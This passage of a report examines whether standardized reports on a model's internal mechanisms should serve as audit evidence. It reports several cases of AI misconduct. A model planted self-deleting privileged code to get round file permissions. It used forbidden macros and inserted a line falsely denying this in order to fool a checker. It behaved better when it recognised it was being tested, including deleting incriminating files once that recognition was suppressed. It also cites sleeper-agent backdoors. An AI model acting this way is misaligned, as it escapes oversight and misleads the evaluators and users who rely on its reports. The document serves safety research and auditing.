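# Standardized reports on a model's internal mechanisms as evidence in third-party AI audits

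## What AI auditors examine and what a report on a model's internals would contain

A large AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose what the network learns, and nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights. The model splits a user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes more numbers, called activations, at each of its layers to produce an answer. Interpretability research studies weights and activations to explain or predict what a model does.

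AI auditors check a system or a company against claims or standards, and they learn much of what they know about a model by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. Developers already summarise such tests in standard documents, the best known being the model card. An equivalent for interpretability, which might be called an internal-mechanism report, would state in a fixed format what someone found inside a model, which method they used, and how they checked the finding. Its usefulness to an outside auditor or regulator would depend on what the methods can establish and how much of that a written report can preserve.

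### Third-party audits

A third-party audit is an assessment of an AI system or its developer, against stated claims or standards, by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit in this sense does both and draws on non-public information. It also covers matters well beyond the model, including information security, the internal use of unreleased systems and how a company makes safety decisions. A finding about activations could therefore supply only part of the evidence an audit needs, and would not show, for example, whether the model's weights are protected from theft.

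A developer's own evaluation may use the same techniques as a third-party audit, but a different party vouches for the result. The company's staff have better access than anyone else and a stake in the answer, while outsiders usually have neither. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. They also point to government testers in the UK and the US who found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that when a product team examines its own work, "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit". The article also points out that an audit does not hold anyone to account by itself. Other people have to understand the information it produces and act on it, which matters for any reporting format.

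Developers usually invite auditors to examine their models. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how this works among member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors may support either stage by confirming results, bringing an independent method or adding expertise. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

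The eventual readers of an audit report include customers, insurers, investors and policymakers. For them, Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would see the full text, and the public would see a summary or a redacted version. A report on a model's internal mechanisms would have to fit into such a document, most likely as support for one of its conclusions.

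### What an auditor can get access to

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. That is enough to run test sets and to search by hand for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, or a selection of its activations. White-box access gives the auditor the weights, the activations and the gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further).

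Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy the weights. Their comparison of techniques shows that this permits everything full access does except copying. The restriction is important to companies worried about theft but barely limits what an auditor can learn, so the term "white-box access" can reasonably cover both kinds of access.

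Documents and training data are a separate category, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. It also includes source code, training methods, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. An auditor may have plenty of this access but no view of the model's activations, or the reverse. Each kind of access makes the other more useful. For example, an auditor who knows what went into the training data has a better idea of what to look for inside the model.

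How much access an audit needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, writes in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to audit for unlawful discrimination. Commenters told the agency that judging the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require far more access. Diakopoulos adds that access to the weights lets an auditor check whether fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails. According to NTIA, greater access also brings risks: legal liability for researchers, security problems for companies, and loss of privacy for people whose data the auditor might see. Partly because of such risks, Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, with deeper access at higher levels.

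All the interpretability methods below read a model's activations, and some also overwrite them, so none can be used with black-box access. If an interface only exported activations, an auditor could fit a detector to them but could not test what happens when they change. A finding about a model's internals in an audit file therefore comes either from the developer or from an outsider with white-box access, and readers need to know which.

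### Methods that read activations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field as of November 2026. The simplest tool it covers is the probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish the activations produced by two labeled groups of inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements. A linear probe scores each new input as g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector at one layer, W and b are learned parameters, and g converts the result into a probability. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original. If the difference is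 small, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

A probe can still be a very good detector of hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switches on a harmful policy. The experimenters took pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other and used the difference as a detector. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to the activations for triggered and ordinary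 inputs being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A hidden behaviour that changed the activations less might be much harder for a probe to detect.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without choosing a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to convert an activation vector h into a much longer list of features z, only a few of which are active at once, and then to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. A person or a language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. For a given input, an auditor would read a list of the active features' labels and strengths.

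Those labels are guesses about meaning, and the list has gaps. Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned SAE, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features may never or almost never activate. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases it should cover because a more specific feature has absorbed them. The list also omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. So if a feature labelled "deception" doesn't activate during a test, that is only weak evidence that nothing deceptive happened. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend measuring how often a feature activates on the cases where it should, and then intervening to check whether absorption explains the misses.

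The logit lens is cruder and quicker. A model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its last-layer activations by a fixed matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers and produces a ranked list of tokens for each one. Comparing these lists shows roughly where the model settles on its answer. Middle layers may store information in a format the matrix does not fit, so some readings are artefacts. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), estimates how an activation influences later outputs, which gives a closer reading of what the model is working on. It too works best in a band of layers, about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reads one token at a time, and many concepts take more than one token to spell.

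Some newer tools describe activations in plain sentences. In Patchscopes, a researcher inserts an activation from one run into a different prompt designed to make the model put the activation's content into words. LatentQA trains a separate copy of a language model on triplets of activation, question and answer so that it can answer questions about new activations. An auditor could ask such a decoder what goal the model was pursuing and get a fluent reply, but that fluency can mislead. The decoder may work out the original prompt from the activation and then infer a plausible answer from the prompt, which the auditor could have done without examining the model's internals. Barez and colleagues call failures of this sort severe and prevalent in existing decoders.

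### Methods that change activations

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations during a run and recording how the output changes. A common method takes the average activation when the model shows a behaviour, subtracts the average when it does not, and adds the difference v at a chosen strength α, so that an activation h becomes h + αv. Researchers have built such a vector for refusal and can use it to make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. If behaviour shifts reliably with the vector, the direction has some causal influence on it. But auditors can't tell from the shift how the model ordinarily produces the behaviour, because the vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model seldom uses. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

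Activation patching copies activations between two runs that differ in one respect. For example, the first prompt might ask for the capital of France and the second for the capital of Italy. The experimenter runs the second prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information the model uses for the task. Repeating the swap across components gives a map of the ones that matter, called a circuit, with an effect size for each. Patching gives direct causal evidence, but it takes many runs and its results depend on choices a reader might not notice. Lan and colleagues point out that a poorly chosen second prompt can push activations outside their normal range and create spurious effects. Measuring the change in raw output scores rather than in probabilities can also alter the ranking of components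 by importance.

A component can pass such a test and still explain only a small part of the behaviour. Researchers therefore check whether the behaviour suffers when they disable a circuit (necessity) and whether it survives when they disable everything else (sufficiency). Clear results on both are rare because models often have redundant routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

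Probes, SAEs, the logit lens and activation decoders show what can be read from an activation, which is correlational evidence. Steering and patching test causes, because the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect. A researcher can combine the two kinds of method by finding a direction with a probe, removing it from the activations, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information mattered to that behaviour. A null result is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

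Not every audit question needs a causal answer. A company that uses a probe as an alarm in deployment needs to know how often the alarm is right, and can learn that without understanding the mechanism. Problems arise when a report claims more than its evidence supports. A probe can support the claim "the activations distinguish triggered from untriggered prompts." The claim "the model decides to misbehave at layer 20" requires an intervention, and neither probes nor interventions can establish that "the model has no hidden triggers." Barez and colleagues accept probes for triage and for finding sensitive information that a model has encoded, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results alone.

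### Documents a standard report could copy

The model card is the obvious precedent for a report on internals. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that developers, users and regulators could compare models on ethics and fairness as well as performance. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Much of this would carry over to a report on internals, especially the practice of stating intended use alongside results, but none of the sections is specific to the model's internal mechanisms. Developers also write the cards for their own models, so an auditor would have to check a card before relying on it.

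System cards are the longer safety reports that developers publish alongside major models. They describe a model's behaviour and risks, and often cite outside assessors. They have more room than model cards for a finding about internals, but companies decide what to include.

The audit card is closer to what an auditor needs. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that a sound evaluation can mislead when its report omits the circumstances. Drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, they list six things a report should disclose: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the parties protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They recommend including justifications, assumptions and limitations for each.

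They then scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for absent, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. Scope averaged 1.25 and procedure 1.15. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and integrity, which includes how the auditors were chosen and paid, averaged 0.15. No report stated the conditions under which its findings would become outdated. The scale is coarse and measures disclosure, not the quality of the work. Even so, the lowest-scoring items are the ones an outsider would most want to know about a finding on a model's internals.

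*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about benchmarks, test runs and models into one record, and applies this format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. This shows that a reporting format can work at scale for benchmark scores. *Transparent AI* (2025) comes closest to a template for interpretability, with six sections: model overview, interpretability approach, technical implementation, evaluation results, stakeholder assessment and compliance documentation. It is meant for practitioners documenting their own systems, so an outside auditor would have to adapt it.

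### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Accountants have long had standard terms for how good evidence must be. The International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, published in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), applies, as its title says, to assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information". These could include engagements that assess claims about an AI system. The standard requires practitioners to gather sufficient and appropriate evidence before giving a conclusion.

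Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. ciferi's *What is sufficient appropriate audit evidence?*, a guide to the related standard for financial audits, explains that the amount needed depends on how serious the risk of error is and how good each item is. The glossary of the *2009 Auditing Handbook* (2009) defines appropriateness as the quality of evidence. Evidence must be relevant to the particular assertion and reliable given its source.

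Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, applies this idea to findings about models' internals. In Yoo's experiments, the auditor receives each finding as a separate entry with its text, source and caveats, and may cite an entry only where it directly supports a conclusion. The design has auditors check the output of an interpretability tool rather than trust it as an explanation.

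A feature that activates on one alarming prompt would not be sufficient evidence for a finding about a model's internals, and a hundred prompts from the same template would not be much better. The auditor would want varied inputs, repeated runs with different random seeds, and, for a claim with serious consequences, a second method that does not share the first one's weaknesses. A claim that a detector catches one known trigger needs far less evidence than a claim that a model has no triggers.

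Appropriateness is the harder requirement to meet. An SAE feature labeled "lying" may activate when a model reads a novel about a swindler. That finding can be accurate yet have little relevance to whether the model lies to its users. Reliability depends on whether the tool has a known error rate on cases where the truth is known, whether the developer picked the inputs, and whether the model studied is the one customers use. Collecting more evidence with the same fault does not help. For example, if a decoder guesses from the prompt, taking twenty readings does not make them reliable.

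### The fields of an internal-mechanism report

The following list is a synthesis. No single source proposes it in this form.

| Field | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, narrow enough to be wrong, that says whether it concerns information present in the model, a causal influence or a full mechanism |
| Exact model version | An identifier for the weights, any later fine-tuning, the system prompt, and the changes that would void the finding |
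| Method | The tool and its settings, the layers and token positions, and the data behind any probe, SAE or decoder |
| Inputs | How many, where they came from, who selected them and by what rule |
| Result with its error | The effect or score with its uncertainty, false alarms and misses at a stated threshold, and the spread across repeated runs and rewordings |
| Controls | Results with random labels, random directions or random components of equal size, and negative controls, where the true answer is "nothing there" |
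| Limits | Cases where the method failed, behaviour it leaves unexplained, and conditions nobody tested |
| Who ran it | The people and their employer, their access, who paid, and who reviewed the work |

The last row and much of the second come from audit cards. The middle rows follow the evaluation protocol proposed by Barez and colleagues, in which researchers first fix the scope and success criteria, choose baselines, vary the random seeds and settings, and then report the results on five dimensions, favourable or not. The dimensions are whether the method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable the result is, whether the causal claims hold up, and whether people can use the explanation. The controls against cherry-picking come from Lan and colleagues, who recommend running the method on a null case such as a random model, evaluating on random or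 complete slices of data, and publishing the negative cases.

Some of the fields are easier to fill in than to interpret. An AUROC of 0.99 describes how well a detector ranks cases, but a user who must set an alarm needs to know how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold. When the event is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Necessity and sufficiency scores are also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding. A form can require auditors to report these numbers, but it can't yet specify which values are good enough.

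The model version matters because findings can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Developers update models often, and a probe fitted to last month's weights may give wrong results on this month's. If a report named only the product and not the specific weights tested, readers could not tell whether it still applied. A completed sample report also has to let a second auditor repeat the work, which is more demanding than filling in eight fields.

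The full set of checks takes substantial resources, and Barez and colleagues say it could be impractical for large studies. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with audit cards, because auditors have little time for thorough reporting. Biology offers a modest precedent in MIAME, a set of minimum conventions that researchers agreed on in 2001 for reporting microarray experiments so that others could interpret and reproduce them. Lan and colleagues cite it in support of standards that specify the essentials and leave the rest to the experimenter.

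### Whether anyone has adopted such a standard

As of December 2026, no standards body, regulator or government institute is known to have adopted a standard for reporting findings about a model's internals. A committee draft may exist unpublicised, but specialists write as if a standard still needs to be developed. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues stated that the field had yet to establish a standardised system for auditing its experiments. In November, Barez and colleagues called for concrete evaluation protocols and established reporting practices, and offered their own framework as a starting point.

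Official work on AI testing has stayed more general. NIST, the US standards institute, proposed an overarching framework in its 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and did not expect the draft to prescribe particular methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, shows that governments want common practice among third-party evaluators, which is a wider aim than a reporting form for interpretability. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and aims to build internationally recognised approaches to measuring advanced AI.

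Lan and colleagues support such standards more strongly than most, but they say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system for interpretability until practitioners have tested and refined it. They also say that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour when a study passes it.

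## The case for requiring evidence from inside the model

A standard form for internal findings is only useful if audits need those findings. There are two main arguments that they do. The older one is that auditors can't test enough inputs to find every failure from outputs alone. The newer one is that a model may detect when it is being tested and behave better than it does in real use, so even very thorough testing could mislead auditors.

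### What tests of outputs can miss

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts. Auditors have to pick the inputs they expect to be revealing, so what they find depends partly on what they thought to look for. For example, an auditor who never enters a sleeper agent's trigger will not see the harmful behaviour it sets off. Without further assumptions, no finite number of tests can show that a model is free of such failures.

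A model can also give acceptable outputs for bad reasons. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers. An auditor with black-box access also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters if the weights leak, because anyone who obtains them could run the model without the filter.

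The best established benefits of white-box access have little to do with interpretability. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person or a black-box search would be unlikely to find them. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this procedure on an open model and reusing the prompts. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt, which may expose failures whose trigger is hard to find. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that the developer trained the model not to show.

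Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of interpretability with the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers. Comparing sample answers would provide some evidence, but the evidence of even-handedness would be stronger if a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user had identified as conservative or liberal.

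That reasoning is sound, but an auditor would rarely get such a result. A capable model almost certainly represents what a user has just said about their politics, so the classifier would probably succeed. Its success would not show that the model panders, and if it failed, the classifier might have been too crude. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

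Most of the concrete advantages of white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe come from attacks and fine-tuning, which produce harmful outputs that anyone can read. This is a good argument for giving auditors that access, but a weaker one for a report on the model's mechanisms. Casper and colleagues call white-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, and warn that a poor audit can do harm by giving the public unwarranted confidence in a system.

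### Why a recognised test is weaker evidence

The newer argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy post written with the institute AVERI, sets it out. Apollo tests AI models for deception, and its main concern is a model that hides its aims during testing and pursues them after release. The argument has five steps:

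1. Current models can often tell a test from real use.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use.
3. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.
4. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its answers and written reasoning won't show which results to discount.
5. Methods that read or change activations can detect and suppress this recognition, so evaluators need access to the model's internals.

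The loss of evidential value in step 3 follows from probability if a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. The rest of the argument is empirical, except for the recommendation at the end. The most important empirical claim is that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. If a model recognised every test but acted the same anyway, its test results would still be a fair guide to its behaviour outside tests.

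A made-up example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose an unsafe model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it detects no tests, its chance of passing ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting each test, its chance of passing each one is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Ten passes would be strong evidence of safety in the first case and very weak evidence in the second.

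There is direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it then acted covertly. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted it. The experiment required more than black-box access, because an ordinary user can't edit a model's reasoning. But it didn't involve activations, so it doesn't show that evaluators need interpretability.

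Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume every model recognises its tests, and should treat any black-box result as significantly distorted. This may be a reasonable precaution, but it goes further than the evidence, since suppressing recognition made no difference in some published experiments. Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the model's full written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. It also wants them to get activations by default when they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). If a developer steers its own model to suppress recognition, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo would use this access itself, so it has a stake in the recommendation, but it also has first-hand experience of the problem.

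Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 after testing two early versions that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave it in January 2026. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote, printed in the model's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment (behaviour seriously at odds with what the developer intends), but the model very often said that it was in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a significant amount of time, and that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Apollo named time as the obstacle and did not say that access to the model's activations would have solved the problem.

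Anthropic has discounted its own behavioural results for the same reason. Willison (2025) quotes the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card on three extreme scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company withheld the full results because the model had often said it was being tested, and had probably recognised this even when it did not say so.

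### What Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic used interpretability to estimate how much a model's test results were improved by its recognition that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes two stages. In the first, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misalignment, the ten features whose activation had increased most included several related to fake or fictional content, one of which the researchers had labelled "fake or suspicious content". This suggested that training had strengthened the model's internal representation of the tests as artificial, but not that this representation affected its behaviour.

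Next they reran the tests while steering the model away from such features, suppressing one direction at a time. Ten of the directions were features from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which the model could gain from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

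| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it is in a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

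In one honeypot, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it didn't say so.

Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept, so the researchers repeated the honeypot test with ten random features at the same strength. None produced a misaligned action, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. However, Anthropic could not rule out that some of its directions mixed recognition of tests with ethical caution. The researchers also set the steering strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't make the output incoherent, so the 8–9 per cent is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of behaviour after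 release.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without any steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, ten to each honeypot, and tested whether the features' activations could separate good behaviour from bad. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activations separated the two only weakly. Recognising a test seems to explain a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

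Even so, the steering experiment shows that the card's result of 0 out of 100 is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks, because some of it depended on the model treating the scenarios as artificial. The problem seems limited, since even the most effective steering left Sonnet 4.5 no worse than its predecessor. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more prominent. The company recommended that "white-box audits become a standard component of pre-release safety evaluations".

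### Recognition that a model does not mention

A model can recognise a test without saying so, so evaluators can't rely on transcripts to identify which results to set aside. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days, and Anthropic published the institute's findings. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The institute found otherwise by asking the model, which requires no access to its internals.

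It is harder to find out whether a model recognises a particular test while taking it. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in 2026, Anthropic removed test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, then applied an activation decoder at the point just before each of the model's replies. Another model judged whether the decoder's description referred to a test. It clearly did in 7.6 per cent of replies, and in most of these the model's answer and written reasoning contained no such reference. Apollo Research puts the share of replies with silent recognition at 6.5 per cent. About 29 per cent of conversations contained at least some silent recognition.

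In one of these conversations, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace. The model refused, citing the danger of nuclear proliferation. The decoder's output for the same exchange included the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

The decoder's output might have been based on the content of the prompt, because a request for uranium looks like a test to almost anyone. As a control, Anthropic ran the same analysis on about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company. It flagged only seven, so the decoder doesn't flag everything as a test. But ordinary coding work contains little that resembles a test, so the control can't show whether the decoder would also flag a genuine request for uranium. Anthropic acknowledges that false detections could be more common in high-stakes settings. A separate probe for evaluation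 awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the decoder.

Suppressing recognition in an earlier version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Tests of Opus 4.6 gave similar results. The experiments published so far suggest that models are somewhat easier to misuse than their test results imply, but offer little support for Apollo's more serious worry about a model that conceals its own aims.

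Steering may not completely remove a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated Opus 4.6's mentions of being tested, but Anthropic's decoder still detected signs of recognition at a fairly high rate. The model's near-zero rate of misconduct under steering therefore doesn't show what it would do if it believed the scenario was real.

More detailed measurements that Anthropic published in June 2026 made the picture less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, compares three ways of measuring recognition: probes, a decoder, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the conversation was to have been a test. All three gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they agreed only weakly with one another. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different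 kinds of awareness, or that some or all of them may be noisy or biased.

The steering results were also harder to interpret than those for Sonnet 4.5. Of three directions related to evaluation awareness, one clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour. The researchers also tried five unrelated directions as controls, using pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Some of these controls affected misbehaviour about as much, so the rise could be partly a side effect of steering. An auditor who read only the headline result would be too confident about its cause.

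Anthropic continues to report such internal evidence. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it states that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, and it still gives great weight to what models do. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

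### Using internal evidence to explain misconduct

System cards also include evidence from inside a model about why it did something wrong. In one test of Opus 4.6, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a deliberate lie. Anthropic then traced which features had influenced the output. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that earlier result overrode the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had given the number. Anthropic concluded that the substitution was not a deliberate deception, although the model seemed to register afterwards that its statement was misleading. An auditor with only the transcript would have seen the false statement but would have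 had to guess why the model made it.

An early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit certain files, so it planted code in a configuration file. The code would run with higher privileges and then delete itself. The model added a comment saying that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, a plausible technical reason. Anthropic found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as the model wrote and cleaned up the code. In another case, the model used macros (small automated scripts) that the user had forbidden, and inserted a line of code declaring that it had not. The decoder's descriptions referred to fooling an automated checker, but the model's written reasoning did not mention this.

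In all three cases, a careful reader could have found the misconduct in the transcript. Internal evidence helped identify the motive, which matters to a developer deciding what to fix and to an auditor deciding how worried to be. Controlled comparisons are needed to show whether it also uncovers problems that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic also picked the examples from its own models, and for the macros it did not test whether the supposed reasoning about a checker affected the output.

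Anthropic ran such a test on Mythos 5, suppressing directions related to grading during coding tasks. The model's outputs then less often included statements that it had followed instructions or behaved well, and its training scores on those tasks fell. Anthropic describes these effects as mainly superficial and found no serious increase in misbehaviour. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders had not detected the model's awareness of a grader, so a report based on that method alone would have missed it.

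### Whether more realistic tests would be enough

One reply to Apollo is that evaluators should fix the tests. If models behave differently because scenarios look artificial, more convincing scenarios would restore the value of behavioural evidence, and nobody would need to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, lists three remedies: making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing models' awareness of being evaluated. The first two don't require outside evaluators to have access to activations.

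Anthropic's own work gives this reply some support. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic expects evaluation awareness to matter less in more realistic tests. It adds that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough, because developers also need to see the model act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations. Internal evidence therefore could not replace realistic tests.

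Test scenarios have become more realistic, but models still show signs of recognising them as tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic built some scenarios from real coding sessions at the company. These prompted less recognition than invented scenarios. They scored about the same as real use on the probes, but markedly higher on the decoder and the follow-up question. Some scenarios may never be convincing, such as a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic points out that this would matter less if the real event would also seem like a test to the model, since its behaviour in the test would then be representative. The company has no reliable source of real conversations with comparably high stakes to check whether this is the case.

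Observing a model after release avoids the problem of artificial tests. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident without considering the model's public deployment, and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Anthropic likewise cites its experience that earlier models behaved in deployment broadly as it had expected from testing. An audit before release can use evidence from deployment only by assuming that the new model resembles earlier ones.

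Evaluators who build more realistic tests also need to check whether the model recognises them as tests. Asking the model is easy and requires only black-box access, but the question may prompt a suspicion the model didn't have during the test. Probes and decoders avoid this problem because they read activations from the test itself. This may be the most practical use of internal evidence for now, and it requires less from interpretability than judging whether the model is safe. An internal-mechanism report could state how often the model appeared to recognise each test and how its behaviour changed when researchers suppressed that recognition. Because the available measures disagree, the report would need to give the result from each one.

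## The case for relying on behavioural tests

People who oppose requiring internal evidence think an outside audit should rest on what a system does. Some are professional auditors who don't regard explaining a system as part of their job. Others study models' internals and doubt that their own methods are reliable enough to depend on.

### An auditor's reply to Casper and colleagues

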